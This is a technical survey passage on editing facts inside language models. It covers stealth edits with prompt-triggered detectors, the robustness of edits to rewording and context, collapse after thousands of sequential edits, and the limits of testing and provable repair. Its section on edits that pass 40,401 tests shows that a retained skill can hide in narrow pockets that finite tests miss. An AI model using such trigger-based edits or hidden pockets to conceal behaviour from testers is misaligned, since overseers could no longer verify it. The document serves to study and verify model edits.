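Sutton and colleagues left rewordings out of scope and did not measure how often this happens. They expect that making an edit generalise will also make it activate falsely more often. Many other researchers think a correction that works for only one wording has not fixed the error. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) describe such edits as overfitted to the wording of the edited prompt.

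A detector that misses a rewording leaves the user no worse off than before the edit, but one that responds to a prompt it wasn't meant for can replace a right answer with a wrong one, so narrow detectors are better in a model that is mostly right. However, an owner who checks only the target prompt may record the error as fixed while most people who ask about it still get the wrong answer.

A narrow edit is enough if the model already answers other wordings of the question correctly. The owner can check this by trying several rewordings before making the edit.

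### Why different words switch the detector off

Earlier text reaches the last token through attention. In simplified form, an attention component adds

$$a = \sum_i A_i v_i$$

to the last token's feature vector, where $v_i$ comes from token $i$ and the weights $A_i$ add up to 1. A sentence placed before the question adds new terms to the sum and takes weight from the old ones. This happens in every layer up to the edited block, so the changes can build up before the vector reaches the detector.

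A small change in the target's feature vector can switch the correction off. If new text shifts that vector at right angles by $r$ times its length, the cosine with the original is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. At the usual threshold of $\theta=0.005$, the correction switches off when this cosine falls below 0.995, which happens at about $r=0.1$.

A rewording can also end in a different token. "The language of X-Faktor was" ends in a verb, and the name of a language should come next, but "Which language is X-Faktor in?" ends in a question mark. A translation changes every word, so a threshold this narrow would probably miss it, although the studies discussed here use English datasets and give no direct evidence about translations. Even if the detector responded, the model might reply in English, because gradient descent fitted the correction vector to an English answer.

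### What a wider threshold would cost

A wider threshold would catch more rewordings. But a stealth edit applies its correction in proportion to the detector's score, so a rewording receives most of the correction only if the cap extends well beyond it. The table shows this for a hypothetical rewording at cosine 0.97, about 14 degrees from the target. The last column gives the angle within which two prompts count as close under the selectivity theorem.

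| Threshold θ | Radius of the cap | Share of the correction the rewording receives | Prompts count as close within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5.7° | none | 11.5° |
| 0.05 | 18° | 40% | 36° |
| 0.15 | 32° | 80% | 64° |
| 0.3 | 46° | 90% | 91° |

Even at $\theta=0.05$, Sutton and colleagues estimated a worst-case false activation rate of about 10% or more in most layers. At $\theta=0.3$, even prompts at right angles would count as close, and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing. The real rates could be much lower, but no one has published them for stealth edits with wide thresholds.

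Widening the cap also requires rewordings to lie closer to the target than unrelated prompts do. Rizwan and colleagues found that rewordings often don't. For the edit "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can lie closer than the rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". A cap wide enough to include the rewording would then also include the Portsmouth prompt. The researchers measured ordinary distances in T5-small, GPT2-XL and Llama 2, not distances between the normalised vectors that a stealth edit uses, so an owner should repeat the check on the model and layer to be edited.

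Giving each known rewording its own narrow detector causes fewer false responses than using one wider detector. In GPT-J, the theorem limits a single narrow detector's false-response rate to 0.27% on factual prompts. The combined limit for twenty would be at most 5.4%, about half the limit for one detector at $\theta=0.05$. The actual rate is probably far lower, since the block of 10,000 detectors in the earlier test responded to only 0.02% of other factual prompts. This method covers only the rewordings that someone thought to include.

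### Tests with realistic questions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits work under the usual conditions for evaluating question-answering models. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, and edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Each edit started from an unedited copy of the model. Across six editing methods, the edited Llama 2 models answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly, and with GRACE they answered 1.2% correctly. Earlier studies had reported about 96%.

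Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time to find the cause, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. Earlier studies had given the model the question alone and used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer as the model predicts each next one. Yang and colleagues put a task instruction before the question and let the model write its own answer. The scores below are the proportion of answer tokens that the model got right.

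| Input | How the model answers | GRACE | ROME | Fine-tuning (FT-M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | correct tokens supplied | 0.998 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Question alone | on its own | 0.996 | 0.967 | 1.000 |
| Instruction, then question | correct tokens supplied | 0.412 | 0.930 | 0.937 |
| Instruction, then question | on its own | 0.036 | 0.851 | 0.800 |

GRACE is the most relevant method here because, like a stealth edit, it compares a feature vector with a stored one. Its corrections worked almost perfectly until an instruction came before the question. The score then fell to 0.412, which probably overstates how well the corrections held, since even an unedited model can often guess the rest of a name from its beginning.

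GRACE also left unrelated answers unchanged, with a perfect score in all three models tested after 1,000 edits. Stealth edits very likely have the same weakness, though the exact figures may differ because GRACE does not normalise its vectors.

Including the service's instructions in the target prompt avoids this failure, but it makes the correction depend on their wording. The feature vector changes again if the owner rewrites the instructions, or if they contain details that vary, such as today's date or the customer's name. After each rewrite, the owner would have to recompute every detector and check that the old correction vectors still work. Earlier turns of a conversation are harder to deal with because nobody can list them in advance.

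In Llama 3, GRACE's success rate under realistic conditions was, oddly, higher for rewordings of the edited questions (10.3%) than for the edited questions themselves (1.8%). This is probably because the unedited model already answered some of the rewordings correctly, since Yang and colleagues required wrong answers only for the original questions. If so, some errors occur with one wording of a question but not another.

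Measured success also depended on where the answers ended. With the question alone as the prompt, a language model acting as judge accepted 99.2% of GRACE's answers when the test cut them off at the length of the right answer, but only 30.1% when the edited model generated text until it stopped on its own. The edited models often went on to repeat themselves or add false statements. The success rule in the stealth-editing experiments would also have missed false statements after the right answer.

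### Sentences that bring back the old answer

Earlier conversation can also weaken edits that don't rely on a detector. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) placed one sentence before each edited prompt. For an edit that changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might name Jordan, basketball, soccer or something related to one of them, such as Magic Johnson. They counted an edit as successful only if the output contained the new answer and never mentioned the old one.

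After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, 90.9% succeeded without a preceding sentence. This fell to 72.7% with a preceding sentence that contained a word associated with the old answer, and to 46.4% with one that contained the old answer. The strict rule may explain part of the drop, because a model is more likely to mention basketball if the previous sentence did.

In a shorter test, corrections also succeeded less often when a sentence associated with the old answer came from the user (73.9%) than when it was plain preceding text (86.5%). Park and colleagues suggest that models trained to please users may give too much weight to what users write.

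They mainly tested locate-and-edit methods and did not test GRACE or stealth edits. MEMIT changes how the model processes the subject's name, so its edits can survive text that has nothing to do with the answer. Success in the shorter test was still between 92% and 95% after random sentences. A stealth edit may be less robust, because even an irrelevant sentence can move the feature vector out of the cap.

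Newer locate-and-edit methods have reduced the problem. On the same dataset, *SUIT* (2025) reports average success of 74.5% for MEMIT, 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for its own method. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that should leave other stored knowledge unchanged.

A model fine-tuned on a passage may struggle to recall a fact from it when the user leaves out the text that came before that fact. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on passages containing several facts, using ordinary fine-tuning and two variants of LoRA, which trains small added matrices. They then asked about each fact separately. Facts near the end of a passage were harder to recall, with scores for overlap with the right answer up to 56% lower than for facts at the start. When they restored the preceding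 text, without the answer in it, the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

They also proved that a single training step can cause this in a simplified transformer. Suppose that almost all the attention goes to two tokens, a relevant one $p$ and an incidental one $q$. The step links the new answer to the mixture of $p$ and $q$, so the model gives that answer when both are present. Without $q$, the mixture changes, and a token that the model already associated with $p$ scores higher than the new answer.

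A stealth edit depends on context even more, since it stores such a mixture directly and requires a close match. The theorem suggests that simply switching to fine-tuning would not remove the dependence on context, though it does not cover stealth edits.

### When the surrounding words change the meaning

An edited model may also give the new answer when rewording has changed the meaning of the question. Liu and colleagues found that edited models often gave the new answer even to negated prompts. They also reversed the experiment by editing models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asking for the mother language. After such edits with MEMIT, Llama 3 gave the negated answer, such as "English", in 81.5% of cases on one dataset and 43.6% on another. The edit had linked the name to the answer, and the "not" between them had little effect.

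Liu and colleagues excluded GRACE and methods that add neurons, so their results don't transfer directly to stealth edits. A stealth edit requires a match with the whole feature vector, which should keep it from triggering on many prompts with a different meaning. But if the target prompt ends in "is", a negated version can repeat it exactly and then add "not". The detector would then respond at "is", before the negation appears.

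The true-or-false test puts an instruction before the statement, so a stealth edit's detector would probably stay off. The model would then judge the statement as it did before the edit, even though it completes the target prompt with the new answer.

### When other answers depend on the corrected one

If a country moves its capital, a model should also change its answer about the capital's mayor. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, call this portability. It includes using other names for the same thing and reasoning in reverse, for example from the new capital back to the country. They note that many studies have left portability out.

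A question about the capital's mayor has a very different feature vector from a question about the capital, so a stealth edit's detector should stay off. The model would then name the new capital correctly but still give the old capital's mayor. This matters more when a fact has changed than when the model has made an isolated mistake. A model that names the wrong capital in one sentence may use the right one elsewhere, but a model trained before the capital moved would need many related answers corrected.

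Other methods do only moderately better. Zhou and colleagues tested edited Llama 3 models on MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require combining two to four facts. The unedited model scored 29.2. ROME raised this to 42.0, AlphaEdit to 40.2 and MEMIT to 33.8. Fine-tuning scored 71.7, and COIN, a version of fine-tuning designed to reduce the dependence on context, scored 75.9.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of fine-tuning to training on whole statements instead of only the new answer. COIN also trains the model to make similar predictions from the whole passage and from only its last few tokens. On long passages, recall dropped 45% less between the first and last facts than with ordinary fine-tuning. Some dependence on context remained, which the researchers think may be because different facts need different amounts of context.

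Ren and colleagues compared edits with a simple retrieval system, which finds the relevant new text and gives it to the model with the question. In every condition they tested, retrieval did better than all the methods that changed the model's parameters. When the new fact is in the prompt, the model can use it in later steps of its answer, which a correction tied to one prompt does not allow.

### Models that reason before answering

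Ren and colleagues found that edits worked less well in models that write out their reasoning first. The edited model could predict the right next token, but its reasoning often went back to the old answer.

A stealth edit's detector is unlikely to help at that point. Even if the model restates the question during its reasoning, different text will precede it, so the detector will probably stay off. An owner could train the correction vector on a whole reasoned answer instead of the final words, but no published experiment has tested this with a stealth edit.

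*CRANE* (2026) examines models that reason about images as well as text. In one kind of failure, the edited fact contradicted the picture, and the model rejected the fact while reasoning even though the edit had stored it correctly. This happens partly because the edits are tested with invented facts. There should be less evidence against a true correction, although the model's memory may still support the old answer. The study also evaluates the whole chain of reasoning, since a correct final answer doesn't show that the model used the edited fact.

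### Trying to cover rewordings without affecting other prompts

Rizwan and colleagues try to fix misleading distances by training a small network to rearrange the feature vectors. Their method, PENME, trains on pairs of an edited prompt $x$ and another prompt $z$. When $z$ is a rewording of $x$, the training loss is $\tfrac12\|x-z\|^2$, which pulls the two together. When $z$ is unrelated, the loss is $\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-\|x-z\|)^2$, which pushes them apart until they are at least $m$ apart. Each correction then gets its own radius, set slightly larger than the distance to its furthest known rewording.

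This could suit a stealth edit because the original model stays unchanged and each correction keeps its own entry. The selectivity theorem could also apply to the rearranged vectors, as long as the owner normalised them and re-estimated their intrinsic dimension. But the owner would need examples of both rewordings and similar prompts that should not match. The task also looks easier on the training examples than it is on new prompts. Rizwan and colleagues found that new rewordings tended to lie further from the edit than those used in training, while new unrelated prompts tended to lie closer.

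Park and colleagues developed CoRE, which changes how a locate-and-edit method learns its new answer. During editing, CoRE places several distracting texts before the prompt and penalises differences between the resulting feature vectors. When the preceding sentence contained the old answer, CoRE's success rate in Llama 3 was 55.4%, compared with 46.4% for MEMIT. The two methods scored almost the same on leaving other facts unchanged, with 34.8 for CoRE and 34.7 for MEMIT, but the unedited model had scored 48.1.

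In September 2026, Jung and colleagues proposed GLIME, which combines editing with preference optimisation, a way of training a model to favour better responses over worse ones. For each edit it minimises

$$-\log p(y_{\text{new}}\mid x)\;-\;\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y^+\mid u)}{p(y^-\mid u)}\right)\;+\;\lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

The first term teaches the new answer $y_{\text{new}}$ to the prompt $x$. The second uses an unrelated prompt $u$, with a preferred response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, to preserve the quality of the model's other answers. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The third term repeats a few earlier edits. GLIME also removes the part of each update that lies in directions important to earlier edits.

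None of these terms uses rewordings of the target prompt. Jung and colleagues argue that having to satisfy several aims at once discourages the model from fitting the target prompt alone. They applied the edits from the MQuAKE dataset's 3,000-case split to Llama 3.1 8B one after another, using sentences for the model to complete. They then tested the model with questions, and it wrote its answers without help.

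| Method | Target prompts | Reworded prompts | Unrelated prompts left unchanged | Questions combining several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.714 | 0.060 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.209 | 0.079 |
| GLIME | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.379 | 0.184 |

GLIME's corrections held for rewordings almost as often as for the target prompts, and it did better than AlphaEdit in every column. GRACE failed on nearly all the target prompts in this test, so its low score for rewordings is little evidence of how wording affects its corrections. However, GLIME preserved far fewer unrelated answers than GRACE, and the model answered fewer than one in five of the questions that combined several facts.

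GLIME's score of 0.379 on unrelated prompts would be a poor tradeoff for someone who chose stealth editing to protect a model's other answers. GLIME also writes all its corrections into the same weight matrices, so the model's owner can't remove one by deleting a row and a column.

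## What damage can edits do, and can tests rule it out?

Editing methods that write every correction into the same weights can damage a model's other answers, and the damage grows as edits accumulate. Stealth edits avoid most of this damage because each one has its own neuron. With any method, though, an owner can test only a tiny share of the prompts users might write, so tests can't confirm that an edit changed nothing else.

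### How locate-and-edit methods change a fact

ROME, MEMIT and their successors edit the second matrix of a perceptron block, which they treat as a memory. For each token, the block's neurons produce a list of activations, the key $k$. The matrix $W$ turns the key into an output, the value $v = Wk$. To change a fact about a person, the method takes the key $k^*$ at the last token of the person's name. It uses gradient descent to find a value $v_{\text{new}}$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that $k^*$ produces $v_{\text{new}}$, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the solution as

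$$W' = W + (v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*},$$

where $v_{\text{old}}=Wk^*$ and $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, which makes this a rank-one update. ROME uses it for individual facts. MEMIT handles many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

Multiplying the added matrix by any other key $k$ shows what the edit does elsewhere:

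$$(W'-W)k = s(k)\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}), \qquad s(k)=\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

For the target key, $s$ is 1. For any other key $k$, $s$ is zero only if $k^\top C^{-1}k^*$ is zero, which almost never happens with real keys. The edit therefore adds a nonzero multiple of the same vector at nearly every token of every prompt. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps these multiples small on average.

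A detector neuron responds far less to weak matches than a rank-one update does. Suppose that $C$ is the identity matrix and that another key has the same length as $k^*$ and a cosine of 0.1 with it. The rank-one update then adds 10% of the full change, because it has no activation function of its own to suppress weak matches. With its usual settings, a stealth edit's detector gives a feature vector at cosine 0.1 a score of −8,950, which the activation function turns into practically zero.

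A better choice of row can't fully solve the problem either. If the keys to protect span the whole space, the target key is a combination of them, so an update that left all their outputs unchanged would leave the target's output unchanged too. AlphaEdit therefore protects only part of the space. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the protected part had fewer than 20 dimensions out of more than 10,000.

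### Damage that standard scores miss

One edit can make a related answer wrong without lowering the usual scores. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an edit made a Llama model answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly said that Steph Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it said Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The scores for edit success and for unrelated answers were both a perfect 1.0, because such scores typically compare only the first token with the right answer.

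The researchers then had people grade answers to 20 edited questions and to related ones from 0 to 5. After edits with AlphaEdit, the average grade fell from 3.90 to 3.50 for the edited questions and from 3.60 to 2.90 for one of two sets of related questions. Both standard scores were above 96%. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the grades also fell with ROME and MEMIT.

For a larger test, they asked about each fact in several wordings, sampled several answers to each, and measured how much the answers disagreed. Disagreement rose by 12% to 86% after locate-and-edit changes, depending on the model, method and dataset. It also rose by 16% to 79% with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights, so some of the disagreement probably comes from giving the model a fact that contradicts what it learned in training. A stealth edit would increase disagreement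 by design, because it changes the answer to the target prompt but not to its rewordings.

### What happens after thousands of edits

Sequential editing, which means applying many edits to the same model one after another, causes much more visible damage. In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace research on it to 2024, when Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported that editing at scale led to "gradual and catastrophic forgetting". Another team found that a few edits could make a model collapse, and that a jump in perplexity was a useful warning sign. Early remedies limited the size of the changes. RECT discarded the less important parts of each update, and PRUNE stopped the matrix from stretching some directions far more than others.

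These remedies failed over long sequences of edits. After 3,000 edits from CounterFact, Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B no longer gave the new answer to any target prompt, whether the edits were made with ROME, MEMIT, RECT or PRUNE. All four methods also scored zero on reworded prompts and unrelated prompts.

Readers can't see such a collapse in some published tables, because a common scoring rule counts an edit as successful if the new answer is merely more likely than the old one. A model that produces nonsense passes this test about half the time. The collapsed MEMIT model scored 50.3% on its target prompts under this rule.

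One cause is that the small unwanted effects add up. Cao and colleagues write each rank-one update as $\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$, where $\alpha_i$ is the vector that edit $i$ adds and $\beta_i$ determines how strongly each key triggers it. For the key $k_e$ of one edited fact, they define the noise from the other edits as

$$\text{noise}_e=\sum_{(i,j)\neq(e,e)} (k_e^\top\beta_i)\,(\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j)\,(\beta_j^\top k_e).$$

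The noise is large when a key triggers many edits meant for other facts, and when those edits add similar vectors. In one example, an edit makes English the mother tongue of the actress Tanya Lopert, while other edits make Russian and Dutch the mother tongues of other people. Her name also partly triggers those other edits, and the model answers "Russian".

Suppose each of the other edits adds 2% of its vector to a given answer, and all the vectors are equally long. These additions together become as long as one full edit vector after 2,500 edits if the vectors point in unrelated directions, but after only 50 if they all point the same way.

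Growing weights are another cause. For the simplest version of the update, with $C$ equal to the identity, Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that

$$\|W'\|^2-\|W\|^2=\frac{1}{\|k^*\|^2}\big(\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2\big).$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In their experiments, a larger matrix also led gradient descent to longer new values, so each edit tended to make the next one bigger. They derived roughly exponential growth from this and observed it in Llama 3 and GPT-J. If the squared norm grew by 0.1% per edit, it would be about 150 times as large after 5,000 edits.

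The damage extends to tasks unrelated to the edited facts. Models edited with MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT or AlphaEdit fell to near-zero scores on a group of standard language-understanding tests within the first few thousand edits.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Norm anchoring breaks the growth cycle by fixing the length of each new value. Liu, Zhu and colleagues make some trial edits on the original model, measure the typical length $\tau$ of the new values, and rescale every later value to that length:

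$$v_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \frac{\tau}{\|v_{\text{new}}\|}\,v_{\text{new}}.$$

Norm anchoring takes one line of code and did not weaken single edits overall. When edits were applied to Llama 3 one at a time, it delayed collapse from 400 edits to about 1,500 for MEMIT, and from 4,000 to more than 21,000 for AlphaEdit. MEMIT still collapsed after norm anchoring had suppressed the explosive growth of the weights, so that growth is probably not the only cause of collapse.

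Other remedies change the direction of an update. DeltaEdit, from Cao and colleagues, forces each new vector $\alpha$ to be nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones once the accumulated noise passes a moving threshold. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) look at the geometry of the weights themselves. They scale each neuron's weight vector $w_i$ to length 1, giving $\hat w_i$, and compute an energy

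$$E=\sum_{i\neq j}\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|^{-s}, \qquad s>0,$$

which is high when many neurons point in similar directions. In a test with 5,000 edits, sharp changes in this energy accompanied each drop in performance. Their method, SPHERE, removes most of an update's component along the directions in which the original weights vary most.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a large change in energy implies a large change in the matrix's outputs. But rotating all the weight vectors together would change the outputs without changing the energy, so a stable energy doesn't guarantee that an edit did no harm.

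A similar method, GEDIT, instead protects the directions in which the keys for ordinary text vary most. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* and found that results depend heavily on the number of edits per update. When they applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 one at a time, AlphaEdit fell to zero on every measure. It did far better with larger batches, partly because 10,000 edits in batches of 200 are only 50 updates. An owner who fixes errors as users report them would be closer to the one-at-a-time case.

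The table compares AlphaEdit with four newer methods on CounterFact, always in Llama 3 8B. The GEDIT row shows AlphaEdit with GEDIT's protection added.

| Newer method | Edits | Scoring rule for the right answer | Target prompts, AlphaEdit → newer method | Unrelated prompts, AlphaEdit → newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaEdit | 3,000 | most likely of all | 77.1 → 93.9 | 17.6 → 34.2 |
| SPHERE | 15,000, in batches of 100 | most likely of all | 4.4 → 52.9 | 0.6 → 5.0 |
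| GEDIT's protection | 10,000, one at a time | most likely of all | 0 → 77.8 | 0 → 10.1 |
| Norm anchoring | 20,877, one at a time | likelier than the alternative | 66.3 → 98.0 | 50.0 → 60.4 |

The newer methods keep many more corrections working, but their scores on unrelated prompts, in the last column, are less encouraging. For comparison, the unedited model scored 18.1 in SPHERE's test and 89.8 in the test of norm anchoring, where a collapsed model scores about 50. General abilities survived better. With SPHERE, Llama 3 kept its original performance on four tasks, including mathematics and question answering, after 15,000 edits. With Qwen 2.5, however, the researchers stopped at 5,000 edits because further edits caused severe collapse with every method.

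Lifelong normalisation stabilises a different group of editors, which compute their updates from gradients. For each edit, these editors combine the input to the edited matrix and the gradient at its output into one vector $z$, then standardise it as $(z-m)/\sigma$, where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation computed from all the edits so far. When Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this step from three such editors in *More Edits, More Stable*, the editors' performance collapsed immediately.

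They also found that the second half of a sequence of edits worked better when it followed the first half. Early edits improve the estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$, which makes later updates better calibrated. The researchers proved that the updates then stay limited in size and become nearly perpendicular to one another, provided that the distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly. Batches may also matter, since two of the editors made their 20,000 edits in 200 steps. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied CounterFact edits one at a time, UltraEdit, one of those two editors, scored 60.1 on target prompts and 43.9 on unrelated ones, again on a scale where a collapsed model scores about 50.

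### What repeated in-place stealth edits would cost

Stealth edits should avoid both causes of collapse. Each correction has its own row and column, so it doesn't enlarge a matrix that later corrections share. It also adds almost nothing to another answer unless its detector responds. In a transformer, edits to one perceptron block can't change what enters that block for a given text, so its detectors receive the same feature vectors however many corrections the owner adds.

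Each in-place edit removes a neuron. Sutton and colleagues did not measure how the damage accumulates, because they tested these edits only one at a time, and the studies of sequential editing described above compare other methods. We can estimate it roughly from the perplexity ratio of 1.0007 for one in-place edit in Llama 3, where most of the increase came from removing the neuron. If every edit multiplied perplexity by the same factor, the ratio would be about 1.07 after 100 edits and 2.0 after 1,000, at which point each token of the original model's text would be half as likely on average.

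The true damage could be smaller because some losses might cancel. It could also be larger, because the algorithm overwrites the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first, so later edits would probably remove more important ones. Spreading the edits over several layers would overwrite fewer neurons in each layer, but an edit in an earlier layer slightly changes the feature vectors that reach later layers, which could move a target out of its detector's narrow cap.

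As with a single edit, an owner can measure the loss in advance by setting the first 100 or 1,000 neurons on the list to zero and running the usual tests. If the loss is too large, the owner can avoid it by using the jet-pack block, though corrections in the block can still interfere with each other when their target prompts are very similar.

### An edit that passed 40,401 tests

Test results could still be misleading, even for a single edit. In October 2026, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha proved in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that no finite set of fixed tests can certify that an edit has removed a skill. They consider small networks whose inputs are continuous numbers. A network has the skill on an input if a certain output is positive, and an edit removes the skill from a region of inputs if that output is zero or negative everywhere in the region.

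Their proof constructs a network that passes any given set of tests and keeps the skill anyway. Three neurons together compute

$$\text{tent}(x)=\beta\big[\rho(x-c+w)-2\rho(x-c)+\rho(x-c-w)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the ReLU function. The result is zero up to $c-w$, rises to a peak of $\beta w$ at $c$, falls back to zero at $c+w$ and stays there. A finite number of test points always leaves gaps, so the tent fits between two of them. After the edit, the network's output is the tent minus $\beta w/2$. This is negative at every test point and positive in a narrow band around $c$.

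In one example, the network has two inputs. The edited network passed all 40,401 tests on a grid of 201 by 201 points and 300 more at random points. But a solver that analyzes the network's formula found an input for which the skill was intact. The skill had survived in a band of inputs 0.0006 wide, between grid lines 0.002 apart.

The grid contains only 201 different values of the input that matters, so it is a weaker test than its number of points suggests. The band covers about 0.15% of the tested range, so 300 random points would miss it 64% of the time, but 3,000 would miss it only about 1% of the time. Random testing can therefore find a pocket of known size, but the proof allows the pocket to be arbitrarily small, and smaller pockets take more tests to find.

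Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the choice follows a fixed rule. One can run the procedure on a correctly edited network, record every input tested, and place a tent between those inputs. The altered network gives the same answers on them, so the procedure produces the same verdict. The theorem does not cover testers who choose inputs at random or inspect the weights.

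Such failures also arise without anyone constructing them. Uddin and colleagues trained 160 small networks with four or five inputs and searched for edits that passed a full grid of tests, 1,000 random tests and checks on a second skill. In three networks, the solver showed that the first skill had survived such an edit. The regions where it survived took up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. The same search found no such edits in networks with two or three inputs.

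### From removing a skill to changing nothing else

The owner of a corrected language model wants to know whether every other answer stayed the same. The theorem doesn't address this, but the same argument appears to apply. One edited model might differ from the original only on the target prompt, while another also differs on a prompt the owner never tried. A fixed set of tests would give identical results for both, so passing them can't prove that nothing else changed.

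Testing every prompt up to a given length is impractical for the owner, though possible in principle because prompts are made of discrete tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ different ten-token prompts.

An owner who made the edit has a large advantage over a tester who sees only answers. With a jet-pack block, the edited model computes exactly the same thing as the original whenever no detector responds. The owner can therefore check the detectors' scores instead of comparing whole answers. The scores also show how close each test prompt came to receiving a correction, which makes each test more informative, but an untried prompt could still have a feature vector inside the cap.

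### Proofs that cover every input

A worst-case proof would rule out such exceptions. To get one, Uddin and colleagues use a solver to search for an input that breaks the claim. If the solver proves that none exists, the claim holds for the whole region. They used this method on a tiny transformer with feature vectors of eight numbers and proved that an edit removed one skill and preserved another. The proof covers every token sequence of the model's fixed length, including when the tokens' vectors are slightly disturbed.

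As a side effect, the edit reduced the largest disturbance the second skill could tolerate from 0.034 to 0.013, although the skill still worked on every undisturbed input.

Exact proofs quickly become too slow as models grow. With a single attention head and feature vectors of eight numbers, the solver took 230 seconds for one query that included disturbances. With vectors of 12 numbers, it exceeded the 300-second limit. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

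For a larger transformer, with vectors of 64 numbers and two layers, the researchers calculated limits that the outputs were guaranteed to stay within, rather than exact values. This method can fail to prove a true claim but never proves a false one. They proved that the edit's effects held for disturbances of up to about 0.008. Replacing one token with another moves its vector by at least 2.94, over 300 times as far, so the proof does not extend from one prompt to another that differs by even one token.

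Applying such proofs to harmful skills would require an exact definition of the skill, which rarely exists. This is less of a problem for corrections, because the original model's output is the standard for every prompt except the target. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a definition of this type to compare a network with a cut-down version of itself, requiring their outputs to be within a distance $\delta$ of each other for every point near a chosen set of inputs. Comparing the original model with an edited one in the same way would precisely define "nothing else changed" near those inputs.

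### Provable repair

Research on provable repair seeks changes to a network that are guaranteed to correct its known errors. Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced the idea in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), both for lists of inputs and for whole regions of input space. According to *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025), methods that search for faulty neurons and adjust them offer no such guarantee.

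The method closest to a stealth edit is REASSURE, from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021). It works on networks that use only ReLU. These networks divide their input space into flat-sided regions, and within each region the output is a linear function plus a constant. REASSURE finds the region that contains the error and adds a small patch network. One part of the patch acts much like a detector, equalling 1 inside the region and dropping to zero just outside it. The other part supplies the correction.

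In one of Fu and Li's examples, a network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and its output should stay between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6. The patch subtracts half of each input throughout the faulty region, which lowers the output at that point to 1.7. Fu and Li prove that the method can repair any such error across its whole region without changing outputs in regions that don't touch it. A stealth edit has no comparable guarantee. But the proof depends on flat-sided regions, which the smooth functions in most language models don't produce.

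Some repair methods do work on larger networks, but they guarantee less. The method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits only the last layer of an image classifier and guarantees the right class for thousands of listed images. Editing only that layer makes the guarantee easier because, for a given image, the scores depend linearly on the layer's weights. The method keeps harm to other images small but doesn't rule it out. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) reports edits to classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, that provably prevent small disturbances from changing whether a text is classified as positive or negative.

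Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repaired classifiers whose decisions changed with a sensitive attribute. On four standard datasets, their repairs generalised to up to 93.16% of the input space.

If a model always chooses the most likely token, its owner can check that a stealth edit corrected the answer to the target prompt by running that prompt. Proving that the edit doesn't change the model's response to any other prompt is much harder, and proofs of that kind still cover only small networks.

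### How much assurance can an owner get today?

For a large model, an owner can currently combine tests with the selectivity theorem. If none of $m$ randomly drawn prompts activates a detector, the owner can be 95% confident that the true activation rate is below about $3/m$. Uddin and colleagues used this kind of calculation for their surviving pockets. The resulting limit is much lower than the 1.5% calculated earlier from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, because that inequality has to cover every cut-off at once.

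| Assurance | What it covers | What it requires | Result for one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on a random sample | prompts from the same source as the sample | a sample drawn independently of the edit | false activation below 0.015% if none of 19,500 prompts activates the detector |
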